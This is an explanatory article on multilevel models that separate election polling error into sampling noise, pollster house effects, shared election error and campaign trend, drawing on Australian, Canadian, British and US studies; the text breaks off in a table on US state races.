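# Hierarchical models that separate pollster bias, shared election error and campaign trend

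## What the error of an election poll is made of

An election poll estimates how an electorate will vote from the answers of a few hundred or a few thousand people. The estimate almost never equals the result, for several reasons. The sample may differ from the electorate by chance. Each polling firm's own methods can bias its figures toward one party in poll after poll. Some errors affect all polling firms in the same election. Voters can also change their minds between the interview and the vote.

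Once the votes are counted, anyone can calculate a poll's total error by subtraction. Dividing that error among its causes is harder and requires many polls by several firms, preferably over several elections. Since the late 1990s, political scientists and statisticians have done this with multilevel (or hierarchical) models, which estimate all the parts together. The division matters because the parts behave differently. One firm's lean mostly cancels out in an average over many firms, and readers can detect it before election day by comparing the firm with its competitors. Averaging does not reduce an error that all firms share, and nobody can see that error until the count.

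### Sampling error and the margin of error

Chance is the best understood of these causes. Suppose a firm interviews n voters, picked purely at random, from an electorate in which a proportion p supports some candidate. If the firm could repeat the poll many times, its results would scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), which statisticians call the standard error. About 95 in 100 of the polls would fall within 1.96 standard errors of p, and that distance is the margin of error in news reports:

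$$\text{margin of error} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A poll of 800 people in an evenly split electorate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points and a margin of error of 3.5 points. To halve that margin, the pollster must interview 3,200 people.

Firms also weight their samples, counting some respondents more heavily so that the mix of ages, races and so on matches the population. Weighting adds scatter. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, note that firms often ignore this added scatter when they state a margin, although it should raise the standard error of some leading polls by 30%. That would turn 3.5 points into 4.5.

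A poll's reported margin of error applies to one candidate's support. The margin for one candidate's lead over another is about twice as large, because a poll that overstates one candidate's share by chance probably understates the other's. *5 key things to know about the margin of error* (Pew Research Center, 2016) gives the example of a poll with a 3-point margin of error and a 5-point Republican lead. The true lead could be anywhere from −1 to +11 points.

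Published figures on poll error depend on the unit, because an error in the margin is twice the error in a party's two-party share. A party's two-party share is its percentage of the support for the two main parties, leaving out undecided respondents and small parties. A poll with 46% for the Democrat, 44% for the Republican and 10% for neither gives the Democrat 46/90, or 51.1%. The margin is the gap between the two parties, not the margin of error. If a poll gives a candidate 52% of the two-party vote and the race ends in a tie, the poll was wrong by 2 points of share and 4 points of margin. American commentators tend to quote margins, while academic studies of American polls tend to use shares. Where many parties compete, as in Spain or Italy, researchers use each party's percentage of all votes. Some models convert a share p to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which keeps every estimate between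 0 and 100%. Near an even split, 0.2 on that scale is about 5 points of share.

### What the margin of error leaves out

Election polls miss by about twice what their stated margins of error imply. Of the 10,443 American polls from 1998 to 2025 in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, about 23% missed the result by more than their theoretical margin of error, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone. Survey researchers use the term "total survey error" for sampling error combined with all other errors. Those other errors come from whom a firm can reach, who answers, who then votes, and how the questions are worded.

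The first source of error is whom a poll can reach. Every telephone poll misses people without telephones, but the size of the resulting error varies by firm. De Stefano, Pauli and Torelli (2022) point out in *Preelectoral Polls Variability* that some firms call mobile numbers while others use only lists of landlines.

More than nine in ten of the people a polling firm reaches may decline to take part. This doesn't bias the poll if the people who refuse vote like those who respond. If one side's supporters refuse more often, the poll leans toward the other side, and weighting by demographic group does not correct this. For example, suppose a group of voters of the same age, sex, race and education splits evenly between the parties, but its Republicans are only 0.6 times as likely as its Democrats to enter the sample. The group's respondents will then be 37.5% Republican. Weighting can make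 the whole group count for more or less, but it multiplies the group's Republicans and Democrats by the same factor, so the group remains 37.5% Republican in the poll.

Metrick and Wang (2026), in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, estimated the ratio of 0.6 for 2020 from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American academic survey in which researchers check respondents' turnout against voter files. After adjustment for demographics and for how each district had voted before, the survey still understated the Republican two-party share by 16 to 18 points in the average congressional district, in both 2020 and 2024. This is an extreme case because the adjustment did not use the survey's own weights, which account for about 62% of the imbalance on the log-odds scale.

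Polls can also be wrong about who will vote. Roughly a third of eligible Americans sit out presidential elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024), and people predict their own voting badly. Firms therefore apply a likely-voter model, a rule for deciding which respondents to count. These rules are similar across firms, so unexpected turnout throws off many firms' polls at once. The US midterms of November 2026 seem to be an example. Polls of the national House vote in the last three weeks had the Democrats ahead by about 9 points, but they were on course to win by about 14. Morris (2026) re-examined surveys in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* and found that respondents who said they would definitely vote had favoured Democrats by 15.2 points. Morris concludes that good polls reached the right people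 but their likely-voter models then picked the wrong ones. This is not proof, because Morris checked the samples using people's recollection of how they voted in 2024, which would not reveal a shortage of Trump voters who had since changed sides.

Question wording, question order, the choice between telephone and internet, and the weighting method are mostly specific to each firm. De Stefano and colleagues point out that refusals affect all firms, but each firm corrects for them in its own, often undisclosed, way. A shared problem therefore appears partly as differences between firms, so errors do not divide neatly into shared and firm-specific ones.

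### The basic equation

Garcia Montalvo, Papaspiliopoulos and Stumpf-Fetizon (2016), in *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition*, wrote the error of a poll as a sum of four parts. For a single party, their equation becomes

$$y_i = v_e + c_e + h_j + b_e t_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here y_i is the party's share in poll i, which firm j took t_i days before election e, and v_e is the party's share in the result. The common election error c_e is the same for every firm in that election. The house effect h_j is firm j's lean, which is the same in all its polls. The trend b_e is the movement of the polls per day, so a positive b_e means the party polled higher early in the campaign and then fell. The last term, ε_i, is noise specific to poll i.

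Noise includes sampling error but usually exceeds it, and modellers write its variance as

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{n_i} + \tau^2$$

where τ² is the excess variance. It enters as an addition for a reason that Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, spell out: a firm should not be able to drive its error to nearly zero by interviewing enough people. If τ is 1 point, a poll of 800 has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and a poll of 80,000 still has one of 1.0. How much ends up in τ² depends on what else is in the equation. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues have no house effects in theirs, so differences between firms count as scatter.

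The trend term, b_e t, can represent either a real change of opinion or a polling error that fades as the vote approaches, so that the polls drift toward the result. Latent support, θ, is the true share of voters who back the party on a given day, which nobody observes until the election. If the trend is a real change of opinion, θ on day t equals v_e + b_e t, and the errors are c_e, h_j and ε_i. If the trend is a fading error, b_e t is an error too. The equation is the same in both cases. In many models, θ follows a random walk instead of a straight line, moving by a small random step each day. Analysts who work after the election can fix θ on the final day at the actual result, which is called anchoring. This lets them estimate how far the polls were from the truth as well as from one another.

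An invented example shows which pattern in the data each term describes. Three firms poll two elections, once 20 days before the vote and once on the eve, which counts as day zero. Each entry is a poll's error, meaning the poll figure minus the election result, in percentage points of vote share.

| | Election 1, 20 days before | Election 1, eve | Election 2, 20 days before | Election 2, eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
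| Firm A | +3.3 | +2.7 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Firm B | +1.5 | +2.2 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| Firm C | +1.2 | +1.1 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| Average | +2.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

On the eve of the election, the firms' average was 2 points too high in election 1 and 1 point too low in election 2, which is the shared error in each. The average didn't change over the campaign in election 1, but in election 2 it fell by 2 points over 20 days, a trend of 0.1 points a day. Firm A is above the average in all four columns, by about 1 point, and firm C is below it in all four, by about 0.9; these differences are their house effects. Firm B is above the average in some columns and below it in others, and its house effect is close to zero. The few tenths of a point left in each cell are noise.

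The distance between A and C does not depend on the result, so a reader could have noticed it before either election. A firm's lean relative to the average of the firms polling the same race is called a relative house effect. The common errors in the bottom row could be calculated only after the votes were counted.

Even when the election results are known, the table does not determine the house effects and common errors uniquely. Adding 1 point to each firm's house effect and subtracting 1 point from both common errors leaves every cell unchanged. This is a failure of identification, because the two sets of values fit the data equally well and no number of further polls by these firms in these elections would separate them. The usual remedy is to assume that house effects average zero, which is called a sum-to-zero constraint. Any lean common to all the firms then goes into c_e. In a model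 of one campaign that has no c_e, the same constraint amounts to assuming that the firms are right on average.

### Multilevel models and partial pooling

Reading by eye works when every firm has polled equally often. In real campaigns one firm publishes twenty polls and another two, and it would be rash to trust both averages alike. A multilevel model handles this. Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, describes it as a regression whose coefficients have a model of their own, with parameters that also come from the data. For polls, that means

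$$h_j \sim N(0,\sigma_h^2), \qquad c_e \sim N(0,\sigma_c^2), \qquad b_e \sim N(0,\sigma_b^2)$$

House effects follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ_h, and the model estimates σ_h along with the individual effects. It treats common errors and trends the same way. In Bayesian terms, the bell curve for house effects is a prior, which describes the values that are plausible for a firm before anyone looks at its polls. Combining the prior with the polls gives the posterior, which describes the values that remain plausible afterwards.

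The posterior estimate lies between zero and the firm's own average, a compromise that goes by the name of partial pooling, or shrinkage. With a formula from lecture notes by Breheny, the estimate for a firm with n polls is

$$\hat h_j = \frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/\sigma_h^2}\times(\text{average deviation of the firm's polls})$$

Suppose the noise in a single poll has a standard deviation σ of 2 points and house effects have a standard deviation σ_h of 1 point, so the ratio σ²/σ_h² is 4. Two firms both average 3 points above the field, one over two polls and the other over twenty. The estimated house effect is 2/6 of that deviation, or 1.0 point, for the firm with two polls, and 20/24 of it, or 2.5 points, for the firm with twenty. The remaining uncertainty, as a standard deviation, is 0.8 points for the first firm and 0.4 for the second.

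The standard demonstration that partial pooling helps is Gelman's analysis of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes across 85 Minnesota counties. Lac Qui Parle had the highest county average, but that average came from only two homes, as it might for a polling firm with two odd polls. When Gelman predicted each home's radon level from all the other homes, the typical error in log units was 0.84 if every county got the same estimate, 0.86 if each county's estimate used only its own data, and 0.79 with partial pooling. The gain is modest and should be largest for groups with few observations.

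Shrinkage does not reduce the common error. If twenty firms each publish one poll, with the same values as in the earlier example, house effects and noise give their average a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. A common error with a σ_c of 2 points raises that to 2.1, and a hundred more firms would barely lower it. *Hierarchical Models*, a textbook chapter, works through the last polls of 20 firms in the 2016 US presidential race. Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the popular vote comes out close to 100% without a common error, but 80% with one whose standard deviation is 3 points of margin.

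Those 3 points could not have been estimated from the twenty polls alone, because all polls of one election share a single draw of c_e, and a single draw carries no information about spread. Adding firms improves the estimate of σ_h, but improving the estimate of σ_c requires more elections.

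## Models of a single campaign, 1999 to 2008

### A dummy variable for each firm

The simplest way to measure house effects is a regression with a dummy variable for each polling firm, meaning a variable that equals 1 for that firm's polls and 0 for all others. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien took this approach in 1999 to combine American presidential polls from different firms. A common version of the regression also has a dummy for each date:

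$$y_i = \alpha_{t_i} + \beta_{j_i} + \varepsilon_i$$

α is the level of the polls on the date of poll i, and β is the coefficient of the firm that took it. The analyst has to leave one firm out as a reference, and each β then measures the gap between a firm and the reference firm on the same dates. Suppose three firms poll on the same day and report 53, 51 and 49% for a party. The coefficients are 4, 2 and 0 if the third firm is the reference, and 0, −2 and −4 if the first firm is. Subtracting the average coefficient gives the relative house effects, which are +2, 0 and −2 in both cases.

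This regression does not include the election result, so if all three firms overstate the party's support by 3 points, that error goes into the date terms and can't be distinguished from real support.

Date dummies also waste data, because when only one firm polls on a given day, that day's dummy fits the poll exactly and the poll adds nothing to the estimate of the firm's lean. Analysts can avoid this by comparing each poll with a smooth trend line. The political scientist Charles Franklin did so for the race between Barack Obama and John McCain in *How Pollsters Affect Poll Results* (2008), on his blog Political Arithmetik. He covered every firm with at least five national polls and set the average house effect to zero. The effects on Obama's margin ran from just over +4 points for Harris Interactive to almost −3 for Rasmussen's daily tracking poll. The effects on each candidate's share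 were about half as large.

In Franklin's data, Democracy Corps and Zogby had almost the same house effect, about −1 point, but Zogby's polls were much noisier. Democracy Corps's polls stayed about a point below the trend, while Zogby's jumped far above and below it and were a point below only on average. A house effect is also poor evidence of a firm's political sympathies. Democracy Corps was a Democratic firm, but its polls leaned against Obama, probably because it interviewed likely voters, who tend to be slightly more Republican than registered voters or adults.

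Franklin's trend line was sensitive to which firms were polling. In late June 2008, Rasmussen and Gallup tracking polls made up much of the data, and few firms with pro-Obama house effects were polling. Correcting for house effects moved the trend by as much as 1 point in that period, compared with 0.3 points in August. If a trend drifts toward the firms that poll most, the gap between those firms and the trend understates their lean. Estimating the trend and the house effects together avoids this problem.

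### Jackman's model

In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005), Simon Jackman combined different firms' polls from the campaign for the Australian federal election of 9 October 2004. He wanted to know whether the campaign had changed voters' minds, and no single firm's polls were large enough to show this. To have a 95% chance of detecting a true change of 1 point between two polls, at the usual level of significance, a firm would need about 65,000 respondents in each. Australian media polls typically had 1,000 to 1,500.

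Pooling polls from several firms increases the sample. If one firm finds 53% among 1,400 people and another finds 50% among 2,500, weighting each by its precision gives 51.1%, with a 95% interval from 49.5 to 52.6%. But this calculation is valid only if neither firm is biased. If both are biased in the same direction, pooling narrows the interval without removing the bias.

Jackman collected 66 polls, with over 72,000 interviews, from mid-June until the election. Galaxy, ACNielsen and Newspoll interviewed by telephone, and Roy Morgan interviewed face to face except in its last poll. The Australian National University ran a daily online poll with the website ninemsn, with self-selected respondents. Jackman estimated the two-party-preferred vote. Australians rank the candidates on the ballot, and this is the share of voters who rank the Coalition (the Liberal and National parties) above Labor,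 including those whose first choice was a smaller party.

The polls put the Coalition's share between 42 and 54%, a wider range than the results of all 22 federal elections from 1949 to 2001. Differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variance in the polls, while a flexible curve over time accounted for only 1% by itself.

The model has two main equations. The first describes the polls:

$$y_i \sim N(\theta_{t_i} + d_{j_i},\; s_i^2)$$

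The model treats poll i as a draw from a normal distribution. The mean is latent support that day, θ, plus d_j, the bias of the firm j that took the poll. The standard deviation, s_i, is the ordinary sampling error for a poll of that size. Jackman calls d_j a house effect, but with only one election it also contains any error that all the firms share, so d_j = c_e + h_j, where c_e is the shared error in election e and h_j is the part specific to firm j.

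The second equation describes latent support:

$$\theta_t \sim N(\theta_{t-1},\; \omega^2)$$

Jackman modeled each day's support, θ, as the previous day's support plus a random step with standard deviation ω. He allowed any value between 40% and 60% on the first day and fixed θ at the actual result, 52.74%, on the last day.

The model has 120 unknowns: 114 daily levels of support, five biases and ω. It can estimate them from only 66 polls because the random walk ties each day to its neighbours. Suppose yesterday's estimate was 51%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and ω is 0.3 points. Before any new poll arrives, today's estimate is still 51%, but its variance has grown from 1 to 1.09. A firm with a known bias of −2 points then reports 51% from 1,400 interviews. Corrected for the bias, its figure is 53%, with a variance of 1.8. Weighting the two by precision gives the poll a weight of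 38%, so the new estimate is 51.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Engineers use the same calculation, the Kalman filter, to track moving targets from noisy signals. Later polls also improve the estimates for earlier days, since support is unlikely to have moved far in between.

Because the biases and ω are unknown, Jackman estimated them along with the path of support by Gibbs sampling, a simulation method that draws each group of unknowns in turn. Each round draws a path that is plausible given the current biases and ω, then biases that are plausible given that path, then a new ω. Jackman ran 26 million rounds, discarded the first million and kept every thousandth of the rest. His estimates are the averages of the 25,000 retained draws, and the spread of those draws measures the uncertainty.

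Jackman gave the firms' biases a prior with a mean of zero and set its standard deviation at 7.5 points, whereas a full multilevel model would estimate the standard deviation from the data. A prior this wide produces almost no shrinkage. By the formula for partial pooling, even a firm with a single poll of 1,400 people would keep about 97% of its deviation if support were known. The model also has no term for excess variance, τ², so if a firm's polls scatter more than their sample sizes imply, it has to treat some of that scatter as movement in public opinion.

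### Five firms' biases in Australia, 2004

The next table gives Jackman's estimates in percentage points. A minus sign means the firm understated the Coalition. The fourth column is each two-party-preferred figure minus the five-firm average, rounded to whole points.

| Firm | Interviews | Bias, two-party preferred (95% interval) | Relative to the average firm | Bias, first preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
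| Galaxy | Telephone | +0.1 (−2.0 to +1.8) | +3 | +0.4 |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 (−2.8 to +0.6) | +2 | +1.1 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 (−4.6 to −1.2) | 0 | −1.4 |
| Roy Morgan | Mostly face to face | −4.9 (−6.6 to −3.2) | −2 | −3.7 |
| ANU/ninemsn | Online, self-selected | −5.7 (−7.3 to −4.2) | −3 | −6.0 |
| Average | | −2.8 (−4.3 to −1.2) | 0 | −2.0 |

These biases are large for a country where half of the election results since 1949 had fallen within a band of about 4 points. They also vary with the firms' interview methods. Jackman warns against attributing them to online or face-to-face interviewing itself, because the online poll also let respondents select themselves, and five firms are too few to separate the effects of interview method and sampling method. Second preferences were part of the problem. Newspoll and Morgan did better on first preferences than on the two-party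 figure, which depends on where small-party supporters' preferences go. Galaxy estimated this from preference flows at the 2001 election.

The interval for the average bias is about 3 points wide, hardly narrower than the intervals for single firms. Five unrelated errors would have partly cancelled in the average, so most of the uncertainty must be common to all five firms and concern where support really stood during the campaign. Differences between firms are easier to establish. The estimated biases of ANU/ninemsn and Morgan are only 0.8 points apart, yet Jackman puts the probability that ANU/ninemsn had the larger bias at 92%.

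With the biases removed, support appears to have moved fairly little during the campaign. The Coalition had an estimated 50.6% when the prime minister called the election on 29 August, and it had gained about 2 points by mid-September. The estimates change little after that, even though both parties formally launched their campaigns in late September. The probability that the Coalition gained support between the announcement and the vote is 0.977. The Coalition's share of first preferences moved more, from a low of 42.3% in August to 46.7% at the election.

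### Two ways to fix the level of support

Everything in the table except the fourth column depends on Jackman fixing θ at the election result, because the polls alone can't determine the level of support. Support of 51% with biases of +2, 0 and −2 exactly fits the three firms' polls of 53, 51 and 49%, but so does support of 48% with biases of +5, +3 and +1. More polls by the same firms would improve estimates of the differences between the firms and of weekly changes in opinion, but not of the level of support.

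Jackman's prior on the biases does little to fix their overall level. It makes small biases more probable than large ones, but it is so wide that biases of +2, 0 and −2 are only about 1.3 times as probable as +5, +3 and +1. The analyst therefore has to add an assumption about the level.

The sum-to-zero constraint is one such assumption, and it gives an estimate of 51% support in the example. An analyst can apply it on any day of the campaign, and it is a natural choice when there is no reason to trust one firm over another. Franklin defended it on those grounds in HuffPost's *House Effects for All National Polls*, published just before the 2008 vote. He conceded that the pollsters in the middle might not be the most accurate, which only the election result could show.

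The constraint also makes every house effect depend on which firms are in the data. If a fourth firm joins the example with 47%, the average falls to 50%, and the first three firms' effects change from +2, 0 and −2 to +3, +1 and −1, even though their results are the same. Franklin's house effects for tracking polls differed between his post on trackers alone and the post on all national polls, partly because the zero point was different.

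The alternative is to fix support at the election result. If the party in the example wins 48%, and opinion hasn't moved since the polls, the biases must be +5, +3 and +1. In lecture slides on these models, Jackman describes the gain as a move from relative to absolute biases. But the analyst can't do this until the votes are counted.

Before the vote, an analyst can anchor a model to the previous election's result, but the result gives a less precise estimate of support as the time from that election grows. If support moves by 0.25 points on a typical day, an estimate based on a known result has a standard deviation of 0.8 points ten days away and 2.5 points a hundred days away. An analyst who relies on the previous result therefore needs polls from soon after it, and has to assume that each firm's bias has stayed the same in the years since.

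Jackman tried both remedies on the same campaign. In an early version of his paper, prepared for a conference that opened ten days before the vote, he assumed that the firms were right on average. The election result contradicted that assumption. The firms' average bias was −2.8 points, with an interval that excludes zero. If he had kept the constraint, his estimate for election day would have been about 49.9%, a dead heat, in an election the Coalition won comfortably. The fourth column of the table shows the bias he would have estimated for each firm. Newspoll would have looked neutral, and Galaxy, the most accurate of the five, would have looked 3 points too favourable to the Coalition.

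The online and face-to-face polls may have distorted the average. The three telephone firms had an average bias of −1.3 points, with an interval that just includes zero, and their average on first preferences was almost exactly right. If so, the constraint works only when the analyst already knows which firms to leave out.

In Australia's 2019 election, the final polls all gave Labor between 51 and 52% of the two-party-preferred vote, but the Coalition won with 51.5%. Under the sum-to-zero constraint, every firm's house effect in those polls is well under 1 point, and the firms appear to confirm one another. They all overestimated Labor by about 3 points, so choosing different firms would not have corrected the average. The closeness of their results was itself a warning, since five polls of one or two thousand people should usually differ by more than a point through chance alone. Jackman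 notes that many people consider 2019 one of the polling industry's biggest misses. An international review followed, and Australian firms formed a polling council.

A third option is to carry each firm's bias forward from the last election. Jackman recommended this in 2005 as the best way to use his model during the next campaign. The 2007 election allows a rough check, because he later fitted a similar model to it, anchored at both ends. Free Range Stats' *State-space modelling of the Australian 2007 federal election* (2017) lists his estimates and reproduces them closely with different software. This time the model estimated Labor's first-preference vote. Morgan's face-to-face polls had the largest bias of 2007, overstating Labor by 2.7 points. Morgan had also leaned towards Labor in 2004, when only the online poll had a larger bias. Newspoll, ACNielsen and Morgan's telephone polls were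 about 1 point too high in 2007, and Galaxy was 1.2 points too low, but none of these four biases is clearly different from zero.

The correction for Morgan would have helped in 2007. The rest of the evidence is weaker, partly because the two models measured different parties' votes. Carrying biases forward also assumes that both each firm's own lean and the error shared across firms will repeat.

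### Industry bias and house effects

The political scientists Mark Pickup and Richard Johnston made the distinction between those two parts explicit. They separated the bias of the polling industry as a whole from the biases of individual firms, first for the Canadian elections of 2004 and 2006 and then for the US presidential election of 2004. In the notation used for the basic equation, the division is

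$$y_i = \theta_{t_i} + c_e + h_{j_i} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \sum_j h_j = 0, \qquad \theta_T = v_e$$

where T is election day. This combines the two remedies. The house effects sum to zero, so they describe only differences between firms. Anchoring θ at the result then makes it possible to estimate c_e, the industry bias, which is the common election error under another name. Applied to Jackman's figures for 2004, the division gives an industry bias of −2.8 points and the house effects in the fourth column of the table. If the party in the three-firm example wins 48%, the industry bias is +3 and the house effects are +2, 0 and −2.

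Pickup and Johnston (2008), in *Campaign trial heats as election forecasts*, found that a third of the firms that polled the 2004 US presidential race had large and statistically significant biases, but that the industry as a whole converged on the truth. The firms' biases cancelled, as the sum-to-zero constraint assumes.

In Canada, the pollsters' leans did not cancel out. Pickup and Johnston's earlier study found that the industry had underestimated the Liberal Party in both 2004 and 2006, according to Coletto and Breguet's *The Accuracy of Public Polls in Provincial Elections* (2015). Simple comparisons of polls with results give a rough size for the error. An analysis in the magazine Policy Options found that the final polls of 2004 underestimated the Liberals by an average of 5 points in Ontario and 6 in Quebec. All five final polls were too low for the Liberals in Ontario, and four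 of the five were too low in Quebec. For 2006, Political Arithmetik's *Canadian Election Outcome, 1/23/2006* (2006) compared 23 polls from the last week with the national result. The polls understated the Liberals by about 3 points and came within about a point for every other party.

Three of these four elections, counting Australia's, had a substantial industry bias, and in all three the firms' relative house effects did not reveal it. Four elections are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, but they show that the sum-to-zero constraint can fail badly even when several firms are polling, and that its success in one election does not guarantee success in the next.

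Forecasters can also use this division to choose how to estimate each part in a live forecast. Vox Pop Labs' *The Signal Methodology* describes a Canadian forecasting model that re-estimates the firms' biases with every new poll, because other polls are enough to reveal them. The model has to rely on previous elections to estimate the industry's bias.

### Did the polls err, or did voters move?

An anchored model may count accurate polls as biased if many voters change their minds after the last interview, because it measures bias against the election result, while polls measure opinion in the days and weeks before. Coletto and Breguet note that Pickup and Johnston could not say whether the Canadian industry bias came from polling methods or from a late shift of opinion.

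The random walk allows for a late shift in support, but the size of the shift it estimates depends largely on the analyst's assumptions. Suppose five firms poll five days before an election and put a party 2.8 points below its eventual result. If ω is 0.25 points a day, support typically moves by about 0.6 points in five days. Jackman's prior treats the five firms' biases as independent, each with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so their average has a standard deviation of 3.4. Ignoring sampling error, the model would attribute only 0.1 points of the gap to movement and 2.7 to bias. With ω at 1 point, the highest value Jackman allowed, it would attribute 0.9 points to movement.

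The polls supply information about ω, but mostly from earlier in the campaign. The model assumes that the final days resemble the rest. That may be wrong if undecided voters make up their minds at the last minute, or if former supporters of a party return to it in the polling booth.

Canadian pollsters made this argument in 2004. In *For The Record*, a review of its own polling, Ipsos said that 506,851 voters, or 3.78% of the total, settled the election in its final hours. About 340,000 of them were in Ontario and 168,000 in Quebec. Ipsos seems to have calculated these figures by converting the gap between the last poll and the result into votes. If so, they cannot support the explanation, because a polling error of the same size would have produced the same figures.

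There are better reasons to take a late shift in that election seriously. Policy Options points out that Ontario and Quebec, where the polls missed, were also the only provinces where the Liberals did worse than in 2000. Both therefore had many former Liberals who might have come back at the last moment. Opinion in Ontario had also been unusually volatile. In an average of the polls, the Liberals went from 23 points ahead of the Conservatives in mid-May to 2 points behind five weeks later. They then won the province by 13. A random walk with small daily steps would describe that campaign poorly.

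The late-swing argument is much less convincing for Australia in 2004. On the eve of the election, Newspoll had the Coalition at 50% and ACNielsen had it at 54%. An overnight swing of 2.7 points to the Coalition would make Newspoll exactly right, but it would also make ACNielsen 4 points too high instead of 1.3. A late swing changes every firm's error by the same amount, so it can change the estimate of the common error, but it cannot explain why firms polling at the same time disagree and therefore does not undermine the estimated house effects.

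British evidence suggests that late swings are usually too small to account for a large common error. In 2010 the polls overstated support for the Liberal Democrats. In *Why did the polls overestimate Liberal Democrat support?*, Pickup, Matthews and colleagues (2011) fitted a model of daily support and firm biases to polls from the whole campaign, so their results depended less on each firm's last poll. They found robust evidence of an overestimate but none of a late swing away from the party. They could not link the error to any particular choice of method, so its cause remained unknown.

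That conclusion still depends on a model of how opinion moves. Pollsters can test for late swing more directly by asking the same respondents after the vote what they did. British firms did this after the 2015 general election, in which the final polls had the two main parties roughly level but the Conservatives won by more than 6 points. The *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* concluded that late swing explained at most about 1 point of the error on the Conservative lead, or about half a point of vote share. A swing of that size in Australia in 2004 would have left more than 2 of the 2.8 points of common error unexplained.

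## Common error measured across 608 US state races, 2018

Estimating the typical size of the common error requires many elections, because each one gives only one value. The spread of the polls within each race shows how noisy a single poll is, and so how close the race's polling average should be to the result if noise were the only source of error. If the averages miss by more than that, the polls must share an error.

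Suppose that several hundred races have seven polls each, and that the polls within a race scatter with a standard deviation of 2 points. Noise alone would give the poll averages a standard deviation of 0.8 points around the results. If the actual standard deviation is 2.5 points, the common errors must have a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 0.8²), or 2.4 points.

This calculation needs several polls of each race, which earlier researchers rarely had. William Buchanan tried to separate bias from variance in 1986 with 155 polls of 68 elections in nine countries, an average of 2.3 per election. Selb, Chen and colleagues, who adapt the American model below to Germany in *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls* (2023), point out that Buchanan had to assume all 155 polls came from the same distribution. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues had 4,221 polls of 608 state races from 1998 to 2014, about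 seven per race.

### The polls and their errors

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues treated each state's contest for president, senator or governor as a separate election, so c_e in their model is the error that all polls of one state race share. They left out races for the House of Representatives because few are polled, and those few are unrepresentative. To limit the effect of changing opinion, they kept only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign. They measured each poll's error in the Republican candidate's share of the two-party vote.

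| | Senate | Governor | President, by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 241 | 188 | 179 |
| Polls | 1,646 | 1,079 | 1,496 |
| Root mean square error (points) | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Same, expected from random sampling | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 95% intervals that contained the result | 73% | 74% | 88% |

The root mean square error for all the polls together is 3.5 points. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count heavily. The errors averaged about zero for each office, so the polls favoured neither party over the whole period. Polls of presidential races were the most accurate, perhaps because turnout is easier to predict in those years or because firms put more resources into their most visible polls.

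An error of 3.5 points is about twice what random sampling implies for a poll of 800 people. Gelman agreed that this factor of two should not be used as a general rule, in a reply to a comment on *Survey Statistics*, a 2026 post on his blog. Bias does not usually shrink as the sample grows. If a poll of 800 has a typical error of 3.5 points, a poll of 3,200 with the same non-sampling error has a typical error of 3.1 points, which is three and a half times what sampling implies.

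Extra noise cannot explain these errors. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues simulated unbiased polls with twice the variance of random samples, and the averages of the real polls still missed the results by visibly more than the simulated averages did, especially in Senate and governor races.

Changing opinion is also unlikely to explain most of the error. In a second set of 7,040 polls, covering the last 100 days of 314 races, the typical error was nearly the same a month before the election as a week before. This is good evidence that opinion did not move gradually toward the result during the final month. It is weaker evidence against a swing in the last days, which would make polls from both dates wrong by the same amount.

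### The model

The model has one equation for the poll, one for its expected value and one for its variance:

$$y_i \sim N(p_i,\ \sigma_i^2)$$

$$\text{logit}(p_i) = \text{logit}(v_e) + c_e + b_e t_i$$

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i} + \tau_e^2$$

Here y_i is the Republican's share in poll i, and p_i is the average share that polls taken at that time would show. The logit converts a share to log-odds. Time, t_i, runs from 1 at the start of the window to 0 on election day, so b_e is the change over the whole window rather than per day. Each race has its own excess variance, τ_e². The second equation includes the actual result, v_e, so c_e measures an absolute error.

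*Survey Statistics* highlights one of the polls, taken in Tennessee 18 days before the 2012 presidential election. The Republican, Mitt Romney, had 63.4% support among its 609 respondents, and he won 60.4%. On the log-odds scale these are 0.55 and 0.42, so the poll's error was 0.13. Sampling error for a poll of that size has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so chance could easily explain the 3-point miss. Only the other Tennessee polls can show whether they all shared the error.

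Because the model uses a log-odds scale, a given c_e also moves the polls less in lopsided races. A value of 0.1 moves them by 2.5 points in an even race, but by 1.6 points in a race that the Republican wins with 80% of the vote.

The multilevel part of the model gives each race's parameters a common distribution:

$$c_e \sim N(\mu_c,\sigma_c^2), \qquad b_e \sim N(\mu_b,\sigma_b^2), \qquad \tau_e^2 \sim N^+(0,\sigma_\tau^2)$$

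N⁺ is a half-normal distribution, a bell curve around zero without its negative half. The mean μ_c need not be zero, so the polls for an office may lean toward one party on average. The parameters of these distributions have priors of their own:

$$\mu_c,\mu_b \sim N(0,\,0.2^2), \qquad \sigma_c,\sigma_b \sim N^+(0,\,0.2^2), \qquad \sigma_\tau \sim N^+(0,\,0.05^2)$$

An error of 0.2 in log-odds is about 5 points in a close race, so errors of several points are plausible under these priors. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted the model separately for each office. The estimates for a Senate race therefore shrink toward the average of Senate races only.

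### How large the common error was

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues summarised the common errors by averaging p_i − v_e over the polls in each race, taking the absolute value, and averaging the results over races. A second version sets t_i to zero to give the error on election day. The figures are in percentage points of two-party share.

| | Senate | Governor | President, by state |
|---|---|---|---|
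| Average absolute common error | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
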